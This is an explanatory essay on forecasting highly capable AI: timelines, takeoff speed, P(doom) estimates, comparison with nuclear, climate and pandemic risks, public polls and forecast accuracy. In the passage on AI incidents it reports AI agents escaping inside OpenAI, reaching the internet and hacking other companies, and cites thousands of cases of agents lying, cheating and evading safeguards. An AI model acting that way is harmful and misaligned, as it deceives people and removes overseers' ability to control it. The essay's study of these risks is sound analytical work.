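# Uncertainty about when highly capable AI will arrive and how much harm it could do, and what that means for early precautions

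## What is uncertain about the arrival of highly capable AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Informed people disagree by decades about when such systems will arrive. They also disagree about what would follow. It might be a disruption that societies recover from, lasting domination by one company or state, or a world in which people can no longer correct or stop the most important AI systems. Many precautions take years to put in place, so governments and companies have to decide on some of them without knowing when the systems will arrive.

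The transition is the period in which AI goes from assisting people to doing most intellectual work, and the effects of that change on society. A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, best expressed as probabilities spread over many years. Takeoff speed is how quickly AI moves from roughly human ability to far beyond it, or from there to changing the physical world. Severity is how bad the outcome would be, from recoverable disruption to human extinction or some other permanent loss.

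As of December 2026, AI is close enough to these thresholds that people argue about whether it has already crossed one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, was making AI progress about twice as fast as it had historically.

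### Where the disagreement comes from

Part of the uncertainty is about what counts as highly capable AI. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman said he thought so too. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither man gave a definition or a test. A few months earlier, for *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute had asked a panel of experts about a much more demanding milestone, a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The panel's median date was 2050. Huang may have meant a less demanding milestone,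 so his claim and the panel's forecast could both be right.

The term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) has been loosely defined from the start. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Mark Gubrud first used it in 1997 for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and could stand in for people in almost any work that needs intelligence. OpenAI's charter instead defines it in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires only the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten areas of thinking, such as reasoning and memory. On that scale, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, the newest model tested, scored 57%.

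People also confuse how general a system is with how good it is. A pocket calculator is superhuman at arithmetic but can't do much else. The first large language models could attempt almost anything, even though they were barely articulate. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, therefore considers those early models AGI, as he told Musser in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). Joscha Bach, one of the field's pioneers, told Musser that a truly general system would not need the entire internet to learn.

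Hanna and Bender argue in *The Myth of AGI* (2025) that this vagueness is convenient for people raising money, and that the term refers to no particular technology that is about to appear. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord agrees that the term is vague but thinks it is still useful for planning. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers inside the cloud may argue about exactly when they entered it, but the idea of the cloud still helped them decide at the bottom whether to bring ropes. That seems right for planning, but it offers little help in checking a claim like Huang's.

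Ord's own solution is to forecast AI's effects. He asks when AI will be "transformative", meaning powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned (if its aims differed from the ones its developers intended) and already doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several other timelines that people confuse with one another, including the time until AI has taken over AI research and the time until human decisions can no longer change the course of events. Those two points could be years apart.

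Forecasters who agree on the milestone may still use different numbers in their calculations. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a doubling of the pace of progress, but that its evaluators would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Across that range, one year would yield between about sixteen months and three years of progress at the old pace. The available evidence may do little to narrow the range, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of what they had seen.

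Even with perfect measurements, forecasters would have to choose the shape of the curve. A common measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete at a stated success rate, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. Suppose the horizon is three hours today and the milestone requires ten doublings, to roughly a year and a half of full-time work. If every doubling takes four months, the milestone is 40 months away. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, the milestone is 26 months away. By month 40 this second formula gives an infinite horizon, which is absurd but shows how far the two curves diverge. After the first two doublings they differ by only about twelve days, so forecasters can hardly distinguish them using noisy early data.

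The numbers there are invented, but in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) describe real and strong disagreement about how far the time-horizon trend will bend upward in this way, which leads to "vastly different predictions". Three months later, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculated that if the speed-up METR found at Anthropic compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Forecasters can also discover that their model was wrong altogether. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. This is one reason forecasters seldom report a model's output without adjusting it. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures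 Model* (2025), the forecasters say that their final views rest partly on intuition.

The arrival date also depends on what companies and governments choose to do. Lifland and colleagues now expect that an AI good enough to replace a company's entire human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". In the same post they call for a slowdown. If they persuade enough people, this AI will arrive later and the forecast will look wrong, even though it assumed no slowdown. Mowshowitz also says that an agreement among the developers, or action by governments, would lengthen every timeline. No benchmark can measure this kind of uncertainty, because it depends on decisions that people have not yet made.

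### How to read a forecast

Careful forecasters give several dates, each with a probability that the milestone will have arrived by then. That probability is 10% at the 10th percentile, 50% at the 50th percentile (the median), and 90% at the 90th percentile, which leaves a 10% chance that the milestone arrives later or never. The range from the 10th to the 90th percentile is called the 80% interval. Even if a forecaster is well calibrated, the actual date will fall outside this interval about a fifth of the time.

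Ord works through a forecast that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, held in early 2026 for when AI would be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile was 2027, his median was 2030 and his 90th percentile was after 2050. His single most likely year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that such AI would arrive by then.

The most likely year for highly capable AI to arrive can be earlier than the median year, because arrival cannot come before now but could come much later. This concentrates probability in the next few years and spreads the rest over a long period. For example, a forecaster might give 2028 a 20% chance, 2029 and 2030 15% each, and 2031 10%, and spread the remaining 40% evenly over the following twenty years. In this forecast 2028 is the most likely year, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is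 only 20%. That chance reaches 50% at the end of 2030 and 90% at the end of 2046.

In Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues' *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress, 2027 was the year the writers thought most likely, and their median forecasts were somewhat later. Several newspapers compared 2027 with a later median and reported the whole difference as a change of mind. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrected this mistake. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends quoting two points of a forecast, for instance that experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) by 2048 but probable (80%) by 2103. This is good advice, because anyone who hears a single year such as "2030" will picture something like 2029 to 2031.

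Here are three forecasts from 2026 in that form.

| Forecast | Milestone | Early date | Median | Late date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, early 2026 | As good as top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 (10th percentile) | 2030 | After 2050 (90th) |
| Ord, March 2026 | Transformative AI | About 2029 (10th) | 2038 | About a century away (90th) |
| Expert panel, April–May 2026 | Beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2039 (25th) | 2050 | 2065 (75th) |

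The dates in the panel's row assume that most panellists will agree, before 2100, that such a system exists. The Forecasting Research Institute first asked the panel how likely that was, and the median answer was 80%. Multiplying the probability for each date by 80% gives roughly a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance reaches 50% some years after 2050.

Forecasts also change. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave his milestone about a 10% chance of arriving within a year. By November, Lifland and colleagues, including Kokotajlo, gave the same milestone between a 35% and 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Ord's median in August was still 2038, according to a summary of his interview with Wiblin, but he would not rule out arrival within nine months.

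### Why the date affects the damage

Dates alone are not enough to judge how much to worry, so people often use expected loss, which is the probability of a bad event multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a town faces a 50% chance of a flood that would cost 10 million and a 5% chance of a dam failure that would cost 1 billion. The expected loss is 5 million from the flood and 50 million from the dam failure, so the dam deserves more of the town's attention even though the flood is ten times as likely.

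The comparison depends on the 5% estimate. If the true chance of a dam failure were 0.5%, the two expected losses would be equal. Engineers can use records of old dams to estimate that chance, but there are no records of past transitions to advanced AI, so a tenfold error in estimating AI risk is easy to make. Expected losses also don't distinguish disasters the town can rebuild after, such as these two, from extinction, which is permanent.

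Timing affects how much harm AI could do because safeguards have a lead time, the delay between deciding on a precaution and its taking effect. Ord thinks there is about a one in five chance of transformative AI within five years, so on his numbers a safeguard that takes five years to work has about a one in five chance of coming too late. Kokotajlo's early-2026 forecast had a median four years away, which would give a four-year safeguard an even chance of being late. Suppose, for illustration, that the transition does 100 units of damage with the safeguard working and 1,000 without it. The expected damage is 280 units (0.2 × 1,000 + 0.8 × 100) with a one in five chance of being late, and 550 with an even chance. The AI is equally dangerous in both cases, but in the second it is more likely to arrive before the safeguard works, so an uncertain date makes the severity uncertain too.

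The speed of takeoff also matters. Cotra (2026), in *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, proposes measuring it by how many years of progress in physical technology, at the old human pace, will fit into one calendar year once AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On the classic fast view, AI that improves itself becomes vastly superhuman within months and then produces centuries' worth of technology in months, weeks or even days. On what she calls the slow view, AI also has to automate the physical work of making chips and machines before the feedback loop starts, and the world becomes unrecognisable over years. She suspects that most people who doubt the extreme risks expect no takeoff at all, and think AI will only speed up research modestly or keep it from stagnating.

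She thinks this one quantity underlies many disagreements about risk, and the case for that is strong. Two people can both expect AGI in 2028 and disagree completely about the danger. If a six-month lead in AI puts someone centuries ahead in weapons, they can probably impose their will on everyone else, and no legislature will pass a law in time to matter. Ordinary institutions can keep up if the same lead leads only to slightly better batteries. A late arrival with a fast takeoff could be worse than an early one with a slow takeoff, because much of the adapting can begin only once people see what the systems do.

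Extra years before highly capable AI arrives help only if people use them, and they can make some safeguards obsolete. Ord points out that by 2035 different companies may lead the field, export controls may have pushed China into building a strong chip industry, and the people now warning about AI may have lost credibility because nothing dramatic had happened yet. A safeguard designed around the few leading firms of 2026 could be finished on schedule but cover the wrong firms.

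## Whether AI is the hardest large danger to see coming

People who want early precautions often fear that nobody will see the danger from AGI until it is too late. On this view, a catastrophe from AGI would be the hardest to see coming of all those humanity could bring on itself. Inspectors can count nuclear warheads and anyone can check temperature records, but an AI system a few months short of being dangerous may look much like the one before it.

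*The Precipice* (Ord, 2020) uses the image of a precipice for the era that began with the atomic bomb. When Andy Fitch interviewed him about the book, Ord said he pictured humanity walking along a narrow ledge, with a rock face on one side and a drop on the other, and called it "a uniquely dangerous span in humanity's journey". Although he wrote that humanity can "pull back from the precipice", he said he did not have in mind a cliff that people could retreat from. People on a ledge have to reach the other end rather than stop, so their safety depends on how fast they walk and where they step.

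Fitch's questions to Ord drew on a distinction between state risks and transition risks. A state risk lasts as long as some condition lasts, so people should end the condition quickly. Nuclear arsenals are an example, since every year they exist brings some chance of war. A transition risk comes from passing through a change, and care matters more than speed in handling it. The arrival of highly capable AI is mostly a transition risk, which makes it harder to see coming. Eighty years with nuclear weapons have given people many crises and false alarms to learn from, but the world may go through the AI transition only once.

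Ord's subject is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse or tyranny so lasting that humanity never regains its prospects. He told Fitch that you might need a thousand trials to estimate a 1% chance accurately from experience. There are no such trials for AI or any other existential danger, so how easily people can see each one coming depends on indirect evidence.

### Four dangers compared

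A danger is easier to see coming if something like it has happened before, if some instrument shows it getting closer, and if experts agree on how it would unfold and roughly how bad it could be.

| Danger | Past events | Agreed mechanism | Measurable warning sign | Expert agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Two cities bombed in 1945, then several near misses | Yes for war, no for extinction | Warhead counts and alert levels | Strong on the harm, weak on the odds |
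| Climate change | Warming already under way | Yes for warming, no for extinction | Temperature and carbon dioxide | Strong on the cause, weaker on the extremes |
| Engineered pandemics | Natural pandemics, and a disputed laboratory leak | Yes for an outbreak | Cases and genetic sequences, once people are ill | Strong on the danger, weak on the odds |
| AI | Agents that deceived people and broke into companies | No | Tests of ability, but none of how near a catastrophe is | Weak |

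Nuclear war seems the easiest of the four to see coming, but even there the worst near miss stayed hidden for decades. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, a US warship dropped low-explosive depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface. The submarine was out of radio contact, and its captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought that war might already have begun. As Ord tells it, Savitsky ordered his crew to prepare a nuclear torpedo, and the political officer agreed. On any of the other three submarines in the group, their agreement would have been enough to fire it. B-59 happened to be carrying the flotilla's commander, Vasili Arkhipov, who refused. American forces were on their highest alert ever, which correctly signalled the danger of war, but no one could have known from the alert level that the decision to fire rested with Arkhipov.

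Climate change has the best instruments and the best-understood mechanism, yet agreement on it came slowly. Cotra (2026) points out in *Science and speculation* that Svante Arrhenius made the first estimate of warming from human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896. Something like a scientific consensus followed about eighty years later, and the UN's climate panel published its first assessment 94 years after his estimate. An eighty-year wait for AI, starting today, would end in 2106, decades after the median dates in the forecasts above. The comparison makes early warnings look slightly more reliable than they are, because Arrhenius turned out to be right, while the speculative warnings of the 1890s that came to nothing have been forgotten.

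Agreement on how bad warming would be took even longer. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would by itself warm the planet by about 1.2°C, but clouds and water vapour add an amount that was hard to estimate. For some forty years the accepted range for the total was 1.5°C to 4.5°C, until the UN panel's latest assessment narrowed it to between 2.5°C and 4°C. It is still unclear how warming could lead to extinction. Ord told Fitch that he found it hard to imagine climate change destroying humanity, though he could not be more than about 99% sure that humanity would survive very severe warming.

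Pandemics are a well-known danger, but hardly anyone sees one coming. A speaker on the podcast Clearer Thinking recalled that *The Economist*'s outlook for 2020, which a professional team wrote in late 2019, never mentioned a pandemic. Covid was about three months away. Scientists could identify the virus once people were ill. Doctors in Wuhan admitted a patient on 26 December 2019, and researchers found a new coronavirus by sequencing the genetic material in a sample from him. No similar tool can detect a plan to release an engineered virus.

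AI already has a record of smaller incidents. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) lists several from that summer. In May, AI agents broke loose inside OpenAI and soon reached the internet, and in July they began hacking other companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI gave a partial account at the end of July, and in August the public learned that the attack had been much worse than it first seemed. Cotra says there are thousands of public examples of agents lying, cheating and getting around safeguards to finish a task.

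It is much harder to agree on what those incidents predict. In *A bump on the road*, the futurist David Wood (2024) expected it to become clear soon that politicians would lose control of the AI systems that companies were building. A few months earlier, he had compared AI to Vesuvius. An earthquake badly damaged Pompeii in the year 62, seventeen years before the eruption. The people of Pompeii repaired their buildings, but they barely had the idea of a volcano, so they could not recognize the earthquake as a warning about the mountain. The analogy illustrates well how hard it is to interpret a warning, but it is weaker as evidence about AI, since most earthquakes are not followed by eruptions.

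To interpret the incidents properly, people would need to agree on how AI could cause a catastrophe, and even those who are most worried don't agree. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about AI for longer than almost anyone, expects human extinction if developers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, because it would pursue the wrong goals (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, *The Problem*, 2025). Windows on Theory's *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) guesses instead that if AGI turns out badly, the cause will probably be many small failures that add up, rather than any single event. A society watching for a machine revolt could miss those failures.

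Researchers have good measures of AI's abilities, but these soon stop working as AI improves, whereas a thermometer keeps working as the climate warms. Cotra describes a randomised trial in which METR found that the AI tools of early 2025 made experienced programmers slightly slower. Her colleagues tried to repeat it with tools from late 2025, but the design failed because programmers who dreaded being assigned to work without AI dropped out or changed which tasks they worked on. That is itself a sign of rapid change, but nobody can plot it next to the earlier result.

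Experts also disagree more fundamentally about AI than about the other dangers. In 2023, many senior researchers signed a one-sentence statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Ilya Sutskever, the three most cited living scientists in the field. Philip Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, argues that the AI industry itself has imposed the story of extinction by AI, whereas few people who study nuclear weapons think that the bomb-makers invented the danger.

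The claim about the cliff is about half right. Of the four dangers, AI is the one whose mechanism is least clear and on which experts agree least, but it has given more public warnings than engineered pandemics have. If the cliff means extinction, nuclear war and climate change also become much harder to see, because nobody has shown how either would kill everyone. And a danger that people can name and argue about is unlikely to be the least visible of all. In *The problem with P(doom)* (2026), the economist Tim Harford worries that AI is now distracting people from nuclear war, financial meltdown and pandemics. He writes that the most dangerous risks are the ones people neglect because they are busy worrying about something else.

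### Probabilities of catastrophe

In 2020 Ord gave his best guesses for the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. He put it at 1 in 10 from AI whose aims differ from ours, 1 in 30 from engineered pandemics, and 1 in 1,000 each from nuclear war and climate change.

The two dangers with the longest scientific record got the lowest estimates. That is partly to be expected, because scientists who understand a danger can rule out some of the worst cases, which lowers the estimated probability of extinction. They can't rule out much when nobody understands the mechanism. Some of Ord's 1 in 10 therefore reflects ignorance, and better knowledge could move it a long way in either direction.

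Four years later Ord thought that the climate risk had fallen, because emissions were staying well below the worst path and extreme warming looked less likely. He thought the nuclear risk had risen, citing Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a likely new arms race and a collapse in funding for disarmament work. He saw large changes affecting pandemics and AI, some raising the risk and some lowering it. He gave no new figures because he had rounded the old ones to roughly the nearest factor of ten, and none had moved that far.

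Ord took some comfort in 2024 from the fact that language models, unlike the game-playing systems of a few years earlier, were not inherently agents, meaning systems that act on their own in pursuit of a goal. That reassurance has weakened because companies have since turned language models into agents. Cotra recalls that people used to debate whether anyone would build AI agents, connect them to the internet, or let them run without a human in the loop, and developers have now done all three.

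Groups of forecasters have given lower figures than Ord's. When AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023, their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in 2022 in which the median AI specialist gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good record on short-range questions, gave 0.38%. Both groups still ranked AI above nuclear war and engineered pandemics as a cause of extinction.

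Philip Tetlock, who pioneered the study of forecasting skill, is now part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems make the forecasts. Harford explains that these systems estimate the chances of disasters of many sizes. The smallest would kill a thousand people or cost a billion pounds, and the largest would kill one person in ten worldwide. The smaller disasters happen often enough to check the forecasts, and may provide some evidence about the larger ones. The systems put the chance of AI killing around a billion people at under 0.5% by 2030 and under 5% by 2050. They put the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%.

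Individual researchers tend to give higher estimates. Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, gives about 50%. These estimates are nicknamed P(doom), for "probability of doom", and the shared name makes them look more comparable than they are.

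| Who | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe from AI | Next 100 years | 10% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent loss of power | Varied with the question | 5% or 10% (median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |
| AI forecasters, 2026 | AI kills around a billion people | 2050 | Under 5% |
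| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |
| Irving, 2026 | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None, but decided in 2 to 10 years | About 50% |

The highest figure is more than 130 times the lowest. Some of the gap comes from the different events and deadlines, but the specialists and superforecasters differed by a factor of eight on the same question. One person can also give very different answers. Bensinger and colleagues quote Hinton as saying that 10% within twenty years would be a reasonable number to give governments, and as saying in 2024 that he actually thought the risk was above 50%.

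Some forecasts sound like P(doom) but are about something else. Paul Christiano, who leads the Alignment Research Center, told Patel, in *Paul Christiano* (2026), that without a slowdown there was a 1 in 3 chance of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. This is a forecast of what AI will be able to do. To get a probability of catastrophe, he would also need to estimate the chance that such a system turns on people. On that question, he thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting humans control it.

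### Whether the numbers should guide policy

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who write the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, argue that governments should set aside estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction. Insurers can estimate the chance of a house fire from the record of past fires, and astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid strike from a tested theory of how asteroids move. Extinction by AI has no comparable record or theory, so estimates of its probability rest only on personal judgement. Forecasters also can't build a track record of predicting an event that happens at most once.

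An exchange about how to calculate the risk shows how much the result depends on that judgement. In 2023 the writer Max More repeated a list of eight conditions that supposedly must all hold before AI can cause a catastrophe, among them that the AI is deceptive, uncontrollable and able to improve itself. If the conditions are independent, the risk is 0.4% when each has a 50% chance and 17% when each has an 80% chance. Wood, who returned to the subject in *An audacious singularity analogy* (Wood, 2025), replied at the time that this was the wrong calculation because AI can go wrong in many separate ways, each of which adds to the total risk. Eight independent routes to catastrophe with a 5% chance each would give a total risk of 34%. Wood is right that a single chain of conditions leaves out other routes. But nobody can measure the inputs to either calculation, and people who already have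 a view can choose the method that supports it.

Cotra strongly disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about how dangerous AI is, but she has more sympathy for their argument than most people who share her fears do. She compares science to a court, which excludes hearsay even when it is probably true, because courts that admitted it would convict more innocent people. Science is slow for similar reasons. Cotra expects that if governments stopped requiring solid evidence, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write thoughtful AI rules. But she also thinks this caution has "a serious chance of getting us killed" in the case of AI, because the field changes faster than anyone can study it.

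She hopes AI will speed up the science as well. Researchers have far more to test than they did when superintelligence was only a thought experiment, and she thinks they could reach enough agreement to support serious technical standards in time. Agreement is plausible on narrow questions, such as whether a given model deceives its testers. It seems much less likely on the overall probability of extinction, since the superforecasters and the specialists had months to persuade each other and hardly changed their estimates.

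Harford complains that the numbers don't help anyone decide. He describes strategic planners at a large mainframe maker who carefully forecast world demand for computing power but never thought seriously about what form the computers would take. The demand went to laptops and game consoles as well as mainframes, so their forecast could have been perfectly accurate without helping them. Similarly, a government that learned that P(doom) was exactly 10% would still not know whether to protect AI models from theft, restrict their use in biology or slow their development.

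In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026), a *TIME* essay, Irving says he is "not claiming precision" with his 50%. He means it to show that the most fundamental debates about AI's future and safety are still open, and he does not expect anyone to settle them until it is too late to change course. He therefore wants to pause AI development now.

Open questions are weak grounds for an estimate of 50%. An unsettled debate can leave someone at 5% or at 90%, depending on how many things have to go wrong and what probability they started with. But Irving's case for acting doesn't depend on the 50% figure. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, notes that cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. By the same arithmetic, even the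 superforecasters' estimate of 0.38% implies about 31 million expected deaths.

That arithmetic supports a narrower conclusion than it seems to. It gives an alarming answer for almost any made-up probability, which is what Narayanan and Kapoor object to, and it leaves out a precaution's downsides and whether it would work. It does show that the disagreement about P(doom) matters only for some decisions. A measure with small downsides that makes sense at 0.4% also makes sense at 50%. For a measure with large downsides, such as a long worldwide halt, the difference could determine whether it is justified, and the critics are right that no one has an estimate reliable enough to decide that.

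### What the public can see

Polls from late 2026 are strong evidence against the idea that the public had not noticed the danger from AI. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported another September poll, in which about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk. In a third poll, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

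Still, people can worry about AI without seeing a catastrophe coming. They may call its risks serious because they are worried about their jobs or electricity bills. Even in the Quinnipiac poll, which asked about survival, Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening humans. Someone can also be very concerned when a pollster raises the subject and then not think about it again for a month.

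Opinion has also moved unevenly. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI would end humanity. By September 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. Both groups had lived through the same AI progress and incidents, so seeing the danger evidently depends on whom people trust as well as on what happens. But the demand for caution is broad, and it is moderate. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

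Some people have trouble seeing the danger because they would rather not think about it. Gowers admits that he resisted thinking about extinction from AI, partly because he feared what it would oblige him to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe there was a 30% chance that AI would kill everyone within five years, he could look his baby grandson in the face without making a big effort to prevent it. He has now read up on the subject and is still very uncertain. Wood sees the same reluctance in climate politics, where people who think the only remedy is sacrifice look for faults in the science until clean energy becomes cheaper than dirty energy. He expects people to face the dangers of AI more readily if someone offers them a safer kind of AI with the same benefits.

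Even with better polls and braver readers, nobody would know when highly capable AI will arrive. Epidemiologists correctly warned of a pandemic for years before 2020, but nobody could have used those warnings to choose the month to start stockpiling masks. The 73% who are concerned about AI may be thinking of next year or of their grandchildren's old age. Yudkowsky and Soares predict extinction with great confidence in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but they make no confident claim about timing. In *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, on the book's website, they write that nobody knows when smarter-than-human AI will arrive, and that there is a strong chance nobody will know until it is too late for the world to act.

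Some precautions require knowing only that a danger exists. A government can require AI companies to report serious incidents whether superintelligence is two years away or thirty. It is much harder to time a pause for the last few months before AI becomes too powerful to control, because someone has to recognise that those months have begun.

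## How expert and public forecasts of AI have fared

People would have to rely on forecasts to recognise those months in time, and enough forecasts of AI have now reached their target dates to check their accuracy. Most of the recent forecasts about mathematics and coding expected progress to take longer than it did, in one case by almost thirty years. Well-known people in the field have also promised too much too soon, and forecasters who expected little change in the economy have been right so far.

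### Two ways of asking

The research project AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. The latest round, in December 2024, had 1,580 respondents (*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*). Katja Grace, who leads the project, explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that her team writes to every author it can reach from six leading AI conferences and journals, so nobody has to decide who counts as an expert. The 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", because researchers who worry about AI might be more likely to answer a survey about its risks. In that round, which Grace says the others closely resemble, the team wrote to around 20,000 people and about 15% took part.

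These researchers know AI, but few have practice at forecasting, and they earn the same whether their forecasts are right or wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute tried to fix both problems with its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), the source of the 2050 median above. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, along with 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the US public. About once a month they answer five or six questions, each with detailed rules for deciding later who was right, and the most accurate forecasters win prizes. The median expert spends 44 minutes on a survey and the median superforecaster spends 90.

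People who agree to join a forecasting panel may differ from those who decline. Among the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement that takes AI risk seriously, compared with 14% of those invited. When Murphy and colleagues gave that group less weight to correct for this, the results hardly changed.

They also worked out how much of the spread in the forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and how much from each expert's own uncertainty. The variance of the pooled forecasts is the average of the individual variances plus the variance of the individual central estimates. For example, if one expert's central estimate is 10 and another's is 20, and each has a standard deviation of 5, then both parts are 25 and the total is 50. In the real panel, individual uncertainty accounted for 49% of the variance and disagreement for 51%, so about half the uncertainty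 would remain even if a government knew which expert to trust.

### How wording changes the answer

Researchers can give very different answers to questions that look alike. In the 2023 survey round reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked some respondents when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers ("high-level machine intelligence"). They asked others when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply ("full automation of labor"). The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116.

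The forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation are 69 years apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and the two dates should presumably be close. The gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. Grace and colleagues don't know why. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, and thinking about real jobs may remind people of the difficult parts. Only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have guessed when employers would replace their workers, although both questions asked only about what would be feasible.

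Forecasts also depend on whether a survey asks for a year or a probability. Half the respondents named the years by which they would give machines a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of doing every task. The other half gave the chance that this would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. The first group's answers put the 50% point 17 years away, and the second group's put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues weight the two equally because they don't know which is more accurate. A headline date from this survey therefore depends partly on how they chose to combine the answers.

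LEAP has also had a wording problem. In the first round, panellists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, and Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But as a critic pointed out in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the question asked what percentage of panellists would choose each description at the end of 2030. Someone almost certain that progress will be moderate may still expect a tenth of the panel to call it rapid. The institute would then report a 10% chance of something that this person thinks practically impossible. The criticism is right, but it doesn't apply to the questions about test scores, where the forecasters made their biggest errors.

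### Forecasts beside outcomes

Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, joined LEAP as a forecaster in August 2025. Fourteen months later, he compared his forecasts and other people's with what had happened (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). The table shows his forecasts alongside two from the LEAP panel. FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that might take a PhD student several days each, and LiveCodeBench Pro is a set of hard programming problems.

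| Question | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| FrontierMath score, 2030 | Median expert: 75%; public: 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Median expert: 14%; Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success, end of 2026 | Most panellists: about 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours in April 2026 |
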